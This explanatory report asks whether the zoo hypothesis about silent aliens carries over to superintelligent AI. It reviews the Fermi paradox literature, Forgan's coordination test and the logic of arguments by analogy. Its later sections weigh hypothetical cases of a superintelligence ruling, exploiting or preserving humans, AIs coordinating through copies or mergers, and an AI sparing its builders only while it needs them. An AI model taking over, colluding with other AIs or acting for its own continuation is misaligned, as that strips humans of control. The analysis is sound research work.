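# Does the zoo hypothesis apply to AI? Non-interference between the stars and coexistence on one planet

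## What the zoo hypothesis says

The zoo hypothesis is a proposed explanation for why humans have found no sign of other civilizations in the Galaxy. It holds that advanced extraterrestrials exist, know we are here, and deliberately leave us alone, much as a park authority leaves a wilderness alone. The radio astronomer John Ball put the idea forward in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), a three-page paper in the journal *Icarus*. Some people have since applied it to worries about AI. They reason that if beings far more powerful than us would choose to leave us in peace, perhaps a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at practically every task) would do the same. Whether that follows depends a good deal on why Ball's aliens leave us alone.

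### Fermi's question

Probably in the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi was walking to lunch at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. They talked about flying saucers and a recent *New Yorker* cartoon that blamed little green men for the city's missing trash cans. At the table, after the conversation had moved on, Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was. The others laughed because they understood that he meant extraterrestrials. Eric Jones later wrote to the three surviving guests and printed their letters in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985). York remembered Fermi estimating the chances of earthlike planets, life and technology, and concluding that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York also thought, though he remembered this less clearly, that Fermi had attributed their absence to the difficulty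 of interstellar flight, or to civilizations not lasting long enough to achieve it.

Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traced the later, stronger version of the argument to Michael Hart. Hart argued in 1975 that intelligent aliens would have colonized the Galaxy by now, that they are not here, and that they therefore do not exist. The phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977. Gray adds that the argument isn't a paradox, because it depends on guesses that could easily be wrong, such as that colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly and then stay for many millions of years. The criticism is fair, but the question is still a good one.

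The ages involved make the puzzle hard to dismiss. Rocky planets in the Galaxy are about 7 billion years old on average, while Earth is only 4.5 billion. Crawford (2026) points out in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that if life is common, and if technology takes about as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here, the average technological species has a head start on us of 2.5 billion years. Crawford also applies the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations by multiplying the rate at which stars form by factors for planets, life, intelligence and so on. With the most optimistic values, one new technological species arises every year, or about ten billion over the history of the Galaxy. Even if nearly all of them died out long ago, the puzzle would remain, because we would not exist if just one had taken over the Earth for its own purposes at some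 point in the last few billion years.

### Ball's answer

In 1973, Ball thought it unlikely that aliens were trying to contact us, although most people listening for them assumed so. His argument, quoted in *The Laboratory Hypothesis* (Felton, 2022), is roughly that human technology is very young, so hardly any other civilization will be at our stage. The others will be far behind us or far ahead, perhaps by millions of years. On Earth, civilizations with better technology have tended to destroy, tame or absorb those without it, so the only aliens that need concern us are the most advanced, who will be more or less in control. Since they have not interacted with us, Ball concluded that they must be avoiding us on purpose, much as humans do with nature reserves and some uncontacted peoples. In a perfect zoo, the animals would not interact with their keepers or know that they had any.

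Ball used human history to argue that the most advanced civilizations would end up in charge, but in that same history the people in charge mostly did not leave the others alone. The hypothesis relies on nature reserves, which are an exception to this pattern.

de Magalhães (2015), in *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis*, states the idea in a form that splits neatly into three claims:

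1. They know of us. This is the easiest to believe, because Earth's atmosphere has carried a chemical signature of life, detectable across large distances, for more than two billion years.
2. They could reach us. Estimates of the time a civilization would need to explore or colonize the Galaxy come out below 100 million years, which is short beside the ages above.
3. They choose not to disturb us, or even to let us know that they exist.

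Each of these claims could be false while the other two are true. The hypothesis fails if aliens cannot cross interstellar space, or if they have never noticed us. Nobody has direct evidence for the third claim, about choice. Ball assumed the other two and inferred it from the silence.

### Between indifference and experiment

Twelve years later Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, set the zoo among its rivals, in a list of ten possible answers to Fermi's question. Slightly shortened, they are:

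1. There are no other civilizations.
2. Others exist, but they are very primitive and don't know we are here.
3. Others exist at about our level, and might like to talk.
4. Others know we are here and would talk to us if they could attract our attention.
5. Others know we are here and don't care.
6. A few of their scientists are discreetly studying us.
7. They are studying us in some detail, but inconspicuously.
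8. They are studying us and occasionally meddling.
9. We are an experiment in their laboratory.
10. A supernatural god exists.

Answers 6 and 7 are the zoo hypothesis. The interesting thing is how close they sit to two much less comforting answers.

One alternative to the zoo hypothesis is that aliens are indifferent to us. "We pose no threat, and we have nothing they want," as Ball put it, calling this answer likely but very unpopular. We couldn't tell indifference from a zoo, since we would hear nothing in either case, but a zoo's silence is deliberate. In a 2004 revision of *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Ball observed that aliens who hide from us must care about us, or they wouldn't bother to hide. Indifferent aliens would simply carry on with what they were doing, and Ball compared our position in that case to that of ants in Manhattan, who have no idea what it means that people step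 on them. That is a good deal worse than living in a reserve, where the keepers know about us and can try not to harm us.

Extraterrestrials might instead be experimenting on us. Ball raised this possibility in 1973 and, as Felton reports, called it "morbid and grotesque". Experimenters would be as interested in us as zookeepers, but they would interfere. So even if extraterrestrials are curious about us, they might not leave us alone, because a scientist can learn about an animal by watching it or by cutting it open.

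Ball preferred answer 6, the mildest form of zoo, in which a few specialists find us worth a look and the rest of their society has never heard of us. Ball compared us to a species of army ant that the biologist E. O. Wilson knows and cares about but Bill Clinton doesn't. Our survival, Ball cautioned, proves only so much. If someone out there could destroy us and hasn't, either we are worth more to them alive or we are not much in their way, and the second explanation requires no goodwill.

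### Why they might hold back

Ball and later writers have offered five main reasons for restraint. The first is scientific interest: we are worth studying, and knowing about our observers would change us. The second is concern for our development, which Kuiper and Morris argued in 1977 would be cut short by full contact with a superior civilization. Third, we pose no threat, since we can't yet leave our solar system. Fourth, we may have nothing they want. Ball wrote that an Earthlike planet might be to them "what an empty eggshell is to a bird," though he knew that species competing for the same resources can destroy one another. Fifth, the advanced civilizations may belong to what the literature calls a Galactic Club, whose members have agreed to keep away from newcomers until they reach some milestone. Such an agreement would require what Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on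 the Zoo Hypothesis*, calls uniformity of motive, meaning that everyone able to interfere chooses not to.

Of these reasons, scientific interest and concern for our development are motives for leaving us alone. The lack of a threat and the lack of anything worth taking only remove motives for harming us, and they would no longer apply if we became dangerous or the Earth became useful. They also can't explain why anyone would hide from us. The agreed rule is meant to keep many civilizations in line when some might not share the others' motives.

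### Where the hypothesis stands now

Many astronomers find the zoo hypothesis far-fetched. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), which argues for the most mundane explanation that physics allows, gives it as an example of a "rather extreme" one. But *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis...* (Crawford and Schulze-Makuch, 2024) reviews the proposed solutions and narrows them to two. Either technological civilizations are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy, or they exist and are deliberately hiding from us. Schulze-Makuch explained in Big Think that many of the other proposals, such as that civilizations destroy themselves or prefer to stay at home, solve the puzzle only if they hold for every civilization the Milky Way has ever had. He leans towards the zoo hypothesis and Crawford towards rarity, and they have bet a bottle of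 whiskey on whether convincing evidence of technological life elsewhere will turn up within 15 years.

"The zoo hypothesis or nothing" is a weak endorsement of the zoo hypothesis. The hypothesis survives because those who examined it find the alternatives even less convincing, and it is open to the same objection that led them to reject those alternatives. It works only if every civilization follows the rule against interference. Crawford sees no reason to assume that many separate civilizations would all do so, and concludes that technological life is probably rare.

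The physicist Amri Wandel tries to soften the problem by suggesting that aliens may care only about technological species. They would then need to have hidden for only a few centuries or perhaps a few thousand years, which would be much easier. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024), a post on a long-running blog about interstellar exploration, treats this as a possible way to save the hypothesis, though without much enthusiasm. Wandel's suggestion doesn't explain why nobody settled the Earth during the billions of years before there was anyone to hide from.

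Other objections concern the keepers. The science fiction writer James Cambias, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024), argues that any civilization able to police a region of the Galaxy would give off so much heat, radio noise and laser light that those inside the zoo would notice. It would also have to mark the boundary, since other travellers can't respect one they don't know about. *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is vain because it gives humans the central role. Any neighbours with good telescopes would have picked out the Earth as noteworthy long before humans existed, so they would already have been here, in plain sight, when we appeared.

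The zoo hypothesis seems hard to prove. Ball admitted that future observations could refute it but never confirm it, because it predicts that we will find nothing. To get around this, de Magalhães proposed broadcasting an invitation on ordinary television and radio, since anyone observing us must already be monitoring those signals. Crawford favours searching lunar soil for micron-sized specks of artificial material, since even a civilization that hides its ships and signals may be unable to stop its industrial dust from drifting between the stars.

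Nobody has observed such a zoo or its keepers. Mogensen (2026) reported in June, in *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty*, that one of the latest searches found no signals. We would expect the same silence whether we lived in a zoo or an empty galaxy. The zoo hypothesis is a guess about motives that fits this silence, and astronomers know of no case of an advanced civilization sparing a primitive one.

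### What counts as leaving someone alone

The word "zoo" is slightly misleading, because real zoos do very little of what Ball had in mind. The animals see their keepers every day, eat what the keepers bring them and often breed when the keepers decide. Separate terms are useful for the different things a powerful neighbour might do. In this report, the stronger party is the side that could interfere at will, and the weaker party is the side it would interfere with.

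*Non-contact* means the stronger party stays hidden, so that the weaker party does not know it exists. A naturalist who films badgers from a hide, without the badgers noticing, is practising non-contact.

*Non-interference* means that the stronger party does not alter the weaker party's development, whether or not the weaker party knows about it. For example, a ranger who never feeds, treats or culls the elephants in a park is not interfering, even if they see the ranger every morning.

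*Preservation* means that the stronger party keeps the weaker party in existence, on the stronger party's terms. A breeding centre that keeps the last few parrots of a species in cages is preserving that species.

*Coexistence* means that the two live in contact and both live well by their own standards. Luxembourg coexists with Germany, which has more than a hundred times as many people.

Each of these can occur without another. The caged parrots are preserved, but their keepers interfere with them. Health authorities have interfered with foxes without contact by dropping rabies vaccine from aircraft. Non-interference doesn't guarantee preservation, because a watcher that strictly refused to interfere would have to let the species it was watching wipe itself out. Ball's perfect zoo combines non-contact and non-interference. It offers the weaker party no rescue from its own mistakes, and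 it rules out coexistence because the two sides never meet.

Cambias, in a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, doesn't consider that good treatment. He thinks it would be far more decent for the visitors to turn up, introduce themselves and leave if asked. Secret observation gives those being watched no say, and he considers it the attitude of "a scientist watching bacteria".

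## The argument from the zoo hypothesis to AI, and how to test it

The inference from Ball's aliens to AI, the *transfer argument*, has four steps:

1. A civilization far more powerful than ours would have reasons to leave us alone.
2. Those reasons would outweigh its reasons to interfere.
3. A superintelligence would stand to humans as that civilization stands to us.
4. So a superintelligence would have the same reasons to leave us alone, and they would win in its case too.

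Someone could accept everything here about aliens and still reject the conclusion, because only the third step extends the argument from aliens near other stars to AI on Earth.

### Who argues this way

Richard Cocks, who teaches philosophy at SUNY Oswego, makes nearly the whole argument in *Artificial Super Intelligence and the AI Apocalypse*, published in VoegelinView. He imagines aliens who have been doing science for several million years. Their morals must have kept up with their technology, or they would probably have destroyed themselves. They would probably adopt something like the Prime Directive, the rule in *Star Trek* against interfering with less advanced cultures, because they would know the harm interference does. When Māori tribes got English muskets, for example, they used them on each other. Cocks thinks a superintelligence that was morally and intellectually superior to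 us would adopt the same rule. It would let us make our own mistakes, as a sensible parent does with a twenty-year-old, and wouldn't lay waste to human societies, take over our important decisions or put everyone out of work.

A lot depends on the word "morally". Cocks assumes the AI has a good character only for the sake of argument, having just observed that human moral reasoning needs emotions and that nobody knows how a computer could have any. The reason to expect good character in the aliens is that they have survived their own technology for millions of years, which doesn't apply to a superintelligence that could be a week old. The rule is also an odd one for an AI to follow. It forbids giving people technology they couldn't have developed themselves, so an AI that obeyed it would refuse much of the work people build AI to do.

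Others reach a similar conclusion without appealing to morals. They think of learning as compression, in which a mind gets better at predicting the world by finding patterns in it. On their view, a superintelligence with almost any goal would want to get better at this. It couldn't learn much from its own simulations, which only work out the consequences of patterns it already has, so it would need complicated things that it didn't make. The most complicated thing anyone knows of is life on Earth, including human civilization, so the superintelligence would spare us and interfere as little as possible to avoid contaminating its data. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would keep us, in case something in human history helped it beat a rival machine with a different goal. Supporters of this argument point out that humans, as they have grown more powerful, have begun to sterilize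 Mars probes and to keep strangers away from isolated islanders.

This is close to Ball's idea that aliens leave us alone because we are worth studying. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, made a shorter version of the same argument when he said that a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than no humanity, as Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*. But the compression argument only gives the AI a reason to keep something complicated, which needn't be us living as we please. The AI might get more novelty from people toiling in captivity, or from a new species it designed for the purpose. The reply that captivity would spoil the data works only if the AI wants to know about free humans in particular.

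Several other arguments merely resemble the transfer argument. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, starts from rulers and bandits instead of aliens. He asks what would restrain a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) that wanted what humans produce. If people could flee to a rival AI, plundering them would reduce its future income. If they couldn't flee, a patient AI would still take only part of their output, since people who expect to lose everything produce less. If the AI had no long-term stake in them, they could threaten to produce only enough to live on, and it would have to pay in advance for anything more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that humans can neither punish nor escape. His argument assumes that human output would be worth having, which is doubtful if the AI could do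 every job better itself. At best, Thompson's AI would preserve humans while taking part of what they produce, which isn't the non-interference that the zoo hypothesis describes.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues from animals. Ethiopian wolves walk among young gelada monkeys without eating them, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents, which are easier to catch. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, assumes that the AI neither loves nor hates us and gives it selfish reasons to keep us. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* does discuss aliens, but as strangers the AI might one day have to deal with, who might think badly of it if it had destroyed its makers. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues against a different claim, that the solar system is large enough for both humans and superintelligences.

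### When an argument by analogy works

When we argue by analogy, we note that two things are alike in some known ways and conclude that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, gives an example from Thomas Reid in 1785. Reid noted that, like the Earth, the other planets orbit the Sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think living things inhabit them.

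We can't judge such an argument by counting similarities. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of lines, but nobody would infer that lines of equal length gather in groups because white swans do. Some similarities even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives us some reason to think that they could live on Mars. But Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and though that made it less like Antarctica than it is today, it was more likely to have supported life then.

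In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed setting out an analogy as a table with a column for each of the two things. The similarities run across the rows, while the connections between one feature and another run down the columns. Hesse set three conditions:

- The two things must share properties that people can observe.
- The connections down the column must be causal.
- No known difference may affect what is essential to those connections.

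For instance, physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid. Hesse held that this analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

Bartha finds these conditions too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning because it attracted the fluid. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve resemblances and this attraction. Bartha instead requires a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the known similarities and the feature we want to infer. There must also be no *critical disanalogy*, a difference that would break this connection in the new case. For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all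 boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the guess, Bartha would check whether everything the proof about rectangles relies on has a counterpart in three dimensions.

For the transfer argument, this means that whatever would make aliens leave us alone must also be present in the AI. Here is the argument in Hesse's form:

| Advanced aliens and humans | A superintelligence and humans |
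|---|---|
| The aliens are far more capable than we are | The AI is far more capable than we are |
| They could destroy us or rule us | It could destroy us or rule us |
| They might find us worth studying | It might find us worth studying |
| They leave us alone | It would leave us alone |

The bottom left entry in the table, that aliens leave us alone, should be the best established, but it is only Ball's guess, and no one has observed it. Reid's analogy started from the known fact that there is life on Earth. Franklin's success doesn't support the argument from the zoo hypothesis, because his analogy also started from something people had already seen, that pointed metal attracts the electrical fluid. Forgan concedes in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* that the hypothesis is hard to analyse rigorously because it assumes so much about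 how alien societies work.

Other arguments about superintelligence do better in this respect. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with real cases in which a similar pattern has already done serious harm. These cases may be poor guides to AI, but they happened. Thompson's banditry also happened, and the wolves do leave the young monkeys alone. The zoo hypothesis offers reasons for restraint that have no track record. Humans have protected some wildernesses and some isolated peoples, but that is evidence about humans, and one can argue from it to AI without the zoo hypothesis.

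How much this matters depends on how strong a conclusion one wants to draw. People often use an analogy only to get others to take an idea seriously. Darwin thought that the analogy with animal breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and went on to look for better evidence. John Stuart Mill apparently rejected Reid's argument because we knew so little about the other planets. Susan Stebbing found it suggestive, since Reid had made only a modest claim. A modest version of the transfer argument, that a superintelligence might have some reason to leave us alone, is believable. But a guess about aliens can't support the stronger conclusion that a superintelligence *will* leave us alone and that we therefore needn't worry about building one.

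### Choosing the comparison to suit the conclusion

Musk has used humans' treatment of other primates to make opposite points about AI. In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he warned that when humans became much smarter than the other primates, they pushed them into small habitats, cages and zoos, and that this was "one possible outcome for us". In 2023, according to the lifestyle site Man of Many, he cited humans' protection of chimpanzees as a reason to think that the right sort of AI would not want to destroy us.

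Analogies like this are common in arguments about AI. People who worry about AI compare it to a baby chimpanzee that someone raises lovingly and that tears off their face when it grows up. Comparing it to a golden retriever would suggest a different outcome. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* favors the domestication of animals over natural selection as a model of how AI develops, which leads to "very different predictions". The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* collects 55 analogies for AI, including an alien, an animal, a slave, a tool and our own creation. The review maintains that an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems too generous when the purpose is prediction, because an analogy can lead people to expect the wrong behavior.

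Some critics want people to rely much less on AI analogies because listeners easily mistake them for models of how AI works. An analogy can explain an unfamiliar idea or help someone picture it without being evidence of anything. It can also serve as one example from a class of similar cases, which we can use to estimate how often something happens. That estimate does bear on what AI will do, but only if we look for all the relevant cases and not just the ones we like. A fair list of stronger parties that met weaker ones would include both nature reserves and the extinction of the dodo. We know of no meetings between civilizations from different stars.

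*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly dismisses as wishful thinking the hope that AI will preserve us as conservationists preserve wildlife. People campaign for pandas but forget the giant earwig, and many would be glad if malarial mosquitoes died out. If we could, we might also alter screwworm flies, whose larvae eat their way out of living animals. An AI with a similar urge to preserve might keep humans but alter us to remove loneliness, or music. The supplement's main objection is that AI will end up with strange desires of its own and probably no urge to preserve us at all. That objection is also a forecast and needs its own evidence.

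Critics of analogies would rather reason from what AI is actually like. Companies build it, train it on human writing and put it to work among people, and the critics expect this to continue. Defenders of analogies reply that calling this a straightforward extrapolation hides a judgement about which trends will last. Nobody has a full theory of how today's systems think, let alone their successors, so the forecast rests on intuition, which probably comes from a comparison the forecaster hasn't mentioned. An analogy at least makes the comparison explicit, so others can criticise it. Some defenders add that comparisons with today's chatbots could mislead us more than comparisons with aliens, because chatbots are familiar enough to make us overconfident.

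This is a fair reply, but it only shows that forecasting without analogies is shaky too. It doesn't make the zoo hypothesis any firmer.

### How alike AI and aliens are

The comparison between aliens and AI has some merit. Aliens who could reach us would probably be far more capable than humans, as a superintelligence would be. They might well be machines, since machines should survive a journey between stars more easily than living bodies. Like an AI's, their minds could be very unlike ours, and we wouldn't know how to tell whether they were conscious.

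Extraterrestrials and AI would also both need somewhere to put their equipment. Machines that settled on a planet would want power stations and computers all over it, and AI companies are already building these on Earth. This similarity is a reason to doubt that either would show restraint.

The differences between AI and aliens are at least as striking. Humans make AI on Earth and have some influence over how it turns out, but none over what aliens are like. AI has been arriving gradually, while aliens might arrive all at once with their technology fully developed. AI needs human infrastructure and humans are coming to depend on AI, whereas aliens would have managed without us for their whole history.

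Contact with AI also differs from contact with aliens. Governments would probably try to conduct a first meeting with aliens through a few official channels, but people talk to AI on millions of devices, and it answers in their own languages because it learned from what humans wrote. Engineers can also read and change the numbers that make up an AI's neural network, though they understand only part of what they read, and they are unlikely to have the same access to an alien brain.

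Some of these differences sound reassuring and others don't. Counting them would be no more use than counting similarities.

### Three questions about each difference

A difference between aliens and AI matters to the transfer argument only if it affects why the stronger party would hold back or why it would interfere. That gives three questions to ask:

1. Does the difference remove a reason for restraint that the aliens would have had?
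2. Does it add a reason to interfere that the aliens would not have had?
3. Does it add a new reason for restraint?

If the answer is no each time, we can ignore the difference. For example, it wouldn't matter if aliens breathed methane. A single difference can also do all three things at once, and then we have to weigh the results against each other.

The transfer argument gets weaker whenever AI lacks one of the aliens' reasons for restraint or has an extra reason to interfere. A reason for restraint that only AI has could make humans safer, but it wouldn't repair the argument, because that safety would have nothing to do with the zoo hypothesis.

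*Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* criticizes Bartha's account for depending on ambiguous terms such as "relevant" and "critical". The three questions make it clearer what counts as critical here, but they don't measure how strong each reason for restraint is. A difference might remove a reason that was already weak, and we would have to notice that ourselves.

*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) proposes that the keepers of the zoo are an AI, partly because a network of merged AIs would have no rogue members to break the rule against contact. Such an AI might ignore us because it had better uses for its resources. It might also leave us alone on purpose, because humans could one day independently develop an AI with algorithms so different from its own that it could learn something from them, and interfering would spoil this.

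The alien AI's reason for restraint largely disappears for an AI that humans have built. The alien AI was waiting for something that had developed independently of it. An AI built on Earth would probably find little to surprise it in another AI that came from the same laboratories and was trained on much the same text.

The difference also gives a superintelligence on Earth a reason to interfere. A second superintelligence here could become its rival, so it might want to stop us from building one. An alien AI many light years away could wait to see what we built with less risk.

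An AI may also have a new reason for restraint. If only the people who built it could keep it running, it would have a reason to spare them for as long as that remained true.

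## What interstellar distance does, and what changes without it

Distance helps the zoo hypothesis because aliens who live far away can leave us alone by staying where they are. But distance also makes it hard for many civilizations to agree to stay away, and the zoo ends as soon as one of them makes contact. Both effects change for an AI on Earth.

### Staying away

A civilization 3,000 light-years away can leave the Earth alone without any effort. It doesn't need a policy about humans, or even need to know that they exist. Interfering would take effort, because it would mean a journey of at least 3,000 years to a planet that may have nothing the civilization wants.

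A small civilization can survive alongside a large one without the large one's goodwill, as one computer model shows. In *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), simulated civilizations spread from star to star, and in one case a small civilization survived in a galaxy dominated by a large one because the large one had stopped growing. The large civilization's planets had run out of colonization attempts, had no other planets within reach, or had neighbours so unsuitable that colonies there kept dying out. The paper counts this case in favour of the zoo hypothesis, on the grounds that large civilizations may have no interest in taking over small ones, but the large civilization in the simulation never decided to spare the small one.

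In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, Alex De Visscher suggests that an alien AI might ignore us for a similar reason, because it would probably see living beings unrelated to itself as neither a threat nor a resource. At interstellar distances, that indifference is enough to keep us safe.

Distance protects us less well over very long periods. Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman modelled colonists who travelled at no more than one per cent of the speed of light (described in Centauri Dreams, 2012). At the rate they spread, they would still have crossed the Galaxy in under 50 million years, and the largest empty pocket they left was about 30 light-years across. The Earth has existed for ninety times that long. If even one civilization expanded in this way, somebody must have decided to pass the Earth by or to keep others off it.

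Keeping others out would take a lot of work. Centauri Dreams, discussing Cambias's objections, remarked that the keepers would have to maintain their reserve for practically geological periods. But they would do nearly all of that work at the boundary and could leave whatever was inside alone.

An AI on Earth already shares the planet with humans. It runs on computers that need land, electricity and cooling water, which people in the same places also want. To leave humans alone, it would have to consider them every time it built something, for as long as both remained on Earth. Humans have the same problem when they try to leave other people alone. India, for example, has to patrol the sea around North Sentinel Island to keep visitors away from the islanders.

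So a superintelligence would need a reason for restraint strong enough to justify that effort year after year, while distant aliens may need no reason at all. This difference matters most for the idea that aliens leave us alone because we have nothing they want. A civilization near another star would never trouble us if it were indifferent, but an indifferent AI on our own planet could easily put us in the position of Ball's ants in Manhattan.

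### Why everyone has to agree

Michael Hart pointed out the other problem in 1975, which is that the choice not to visit the Earth has to last over time and be shared by every civilization that could come. If the inhabitants of a planet called Vega III had decided in 600,000 BC not to visit, that would explain why they didn't come that year, but not why their descendants made the same choice a thousand years later, or why the inhabitants of Procyon IV and Sirius II also stayed at home.

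In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright and colleagues (2014) describe the "monocultural fallacy" of explaining a whole galaxy's silence by what one culture might do. Supposing that only a few civilizations have ever existed can rescue such an explanation, but it more or less concedes Hart's conclusion that they are rare.

An agreement among our neighbours wouldn't be enough either. Stars circle the Galaxy at different rates, so the civilizations closest to us would change over time. The rule would therefore have to hold almost everywhere, a point Centauri Dreams credits to David Brin.

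Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, suggested that this uniformity of motive could arise if the first civilization set the rule for all the others. Planets began forming about 9.3 billion years ago. If life elsewhere took as long to develop as it did here, with 600 million years to get started and another 3.7 billion to produce complex land animals, intelligent beings could have existed for the last 5 billion years. Hair generated random arrival times for civilizations and looked at the gaps between them. Even in a crowded galaxy, the first few gaps were as long as geological epochs, and the first civilization might have been alone in the Galaxy for up to 300 million years.

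With a lead like that, the first civilization could reach the second's home planet before the second had evolved. It might then start what Hair calls an "unbroken chain of taboo" against interference, which later civilizations would pass on even after the founders had died out. Each newcomer would grow up under the rule, so it wouldn't matter much what the newcomer would have chosen for itself.

Hart's objection applies to this as well, because a taboo that lasts for hundreds of millions of years has to survive every change of culture. Forgan raised the more basic difficulty that a civilization can't follow a rule it hasn't heard of, and news of the rule travels no faster than light.

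### Forgan's test

In *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, Forgan takes each civilization together with the next one to arise, and calculates

H = c²T² − d²

Here T is the time between the two civilizations' arrivals, d is the distance between them and c is the speed of light. Forgan counts a civilization as having arrived once it can receive radio messages from other stars. When the younger civilization arrives, a signal sent at the older one's arrival will have travelled a distance of cT. If cT is greater than d, then H is positive, and the younger civilization could have known about the rule from the start. If H is negative, the younger civilization will already be deciding for itself about contact before it can learn what the others have decided.

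Forgan first tried this on a simplified model galaxy. He placed civilizations at random in a flat ring, at roughly the Sun's distance from the galactic centre, and drew their arrival times from a bell curve. He ran five versions, with between 100 and 10,000 civilizations, 10,000 times each. H changed sign repeatedly along the sequence of arrivals, so the chain of influence kept breaking.

He then used 30 simulated galaxies with a more realistic history of star formation, in which complex life was rare and the gaps between civilizations reached about 300 million years. The chain broke at least once in all 30. It did even worse in a more crowded set of galaxies, where H was rarely clearly above zero. Forgan allowed one exception, a civilization that arose early and lasted long enough to repair the chain wherever it broke, but he thought this improbable.

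The simulations produce these breaks more often than the formula predicts. Light crosses the Galaxy in about 100,000 years, so a lead longer than that makes H positive wherever the two civilizations are. With 100 civilizations spread out as in the toy galaxy, two should arise close enough in time to break the chain in only about one run in sixteen. The principle is sound, but the simulations probably exaggerate how often distance alone would defeat Hair's idea.

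*The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan, 2016) added another obstacle: civilizations die out. In this model, two civilizations counted as connected only if a signal could reach the younger one before it arose and both lasted long enough to communicate. Connected civilizations formed a group with shared customs. A single group took over the Galaxy only if civilizations typically lasted more than about a million years and arose fairly close together in time. Otherwise there were several "Galactic Cliques", each with its own customs.

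Cliques might meet later and settle on a common policy. But Forgan thinks if the whole Galaxy keeps one rule against contact, some civilizations have most likely forced it on the rest by political or military means.

### The same sum on Earth

H is positive only if T is greater than d divided by c. If two civilizations are 3,000 light-years apart, the older one needs a lead of more than 3,000 years. Opposite points on the Earth are 20,000 kilometres apart along the surface, and light travels 300,000 kilometres in a second, so the older of two AIs at those points needs a lead of about 0.07 seconds, less than a trillionth as long. Signals in glass fibre are somewhat slower, but not enough to matter, and even AI that had moved out into the solar system would be only hours away by radio.

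A new AI anywhere on Earth could therefore find out almost at once what rules the existing ones followed, and could negotiate with them. Two civilizations 3,000 light-years apart would wait 6,000 years for the answer to each proposal, and by then either might have become a different civilization.

Enforcement would be easier too. If a distant civilization broke an agreement, its partners would learn of it thousands of years later and need thousands more to respond. AIs on Earth could notice a breach and respond within seconds. But closeness would also help a rule-breaker, because a hostile AI would already be here, whereas hostile aliens might need thousands of years to arrive.

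Forgan's obstacle to a common rule therefore disappears when the parties are AIs on one planet. This difference supports the transfer argument, and would support it strongly if parties that can talk to each other could be relied on to agree.

### Contact without agreement

*Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) points out that many explanations for the aliens' absence ascribe to them universal behaviours that "are not even universal among humans". Light could travel between any two people on Earth in about a fifteenth of a second or less, yet humans still disagree about how to treat weaker creatures. Most countries accepted a ban on commercial whaling in the 1980s, but Norway objected and still hunts whales, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling. Being close enough to communicate quickly makes a shared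 rule possible, but something else has to bring it about.

The whaling ban has nevertheless done some good, and humpback whales have recovered in much of the ocean. Ball's zoo is more fragile because a single message or spacecraft would permanently end the secrecy it depends on. Humans already know about AI, so a defector would have no secret to reveal. The danger depends instead on how much harm one AI could do before other AIs or humans stopped it. The other AIs might contain a weak defector, but their agreement wouldn't help us if the defector was much stronger than the rest.

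Alternatively, a single dominant AI could impose restraint on all the others, as Forgan imagines a powerful clique doing. This would be far easier on one planet than across a galaxy, but the outcome would then depend on that AI's goals.

### Copies and mergers

AIs might agree because they are copies of the same model. A company can run many copies with identical weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds), so whatever one copy is disposed to do in a given situation, the others will be disposed to do too. An alien species that evolved naturally is unlikely to be so uniform, let alone a galaxy of different species.

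The network of merged AIs in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* would be even more uniform and would have no rogues. De Visscher thinks AIs would merge into this network because each would want to absorb the intelligence of any other it met.

This works better on Earth than in the Galaxy De Visscher was writing about. Parts of an AI thousands of light-years apart would get news of each other thousands of years late, and might come to differ as much as Hart's Vegans did from their ancestors. On Earth, the parts could stay synchronized.

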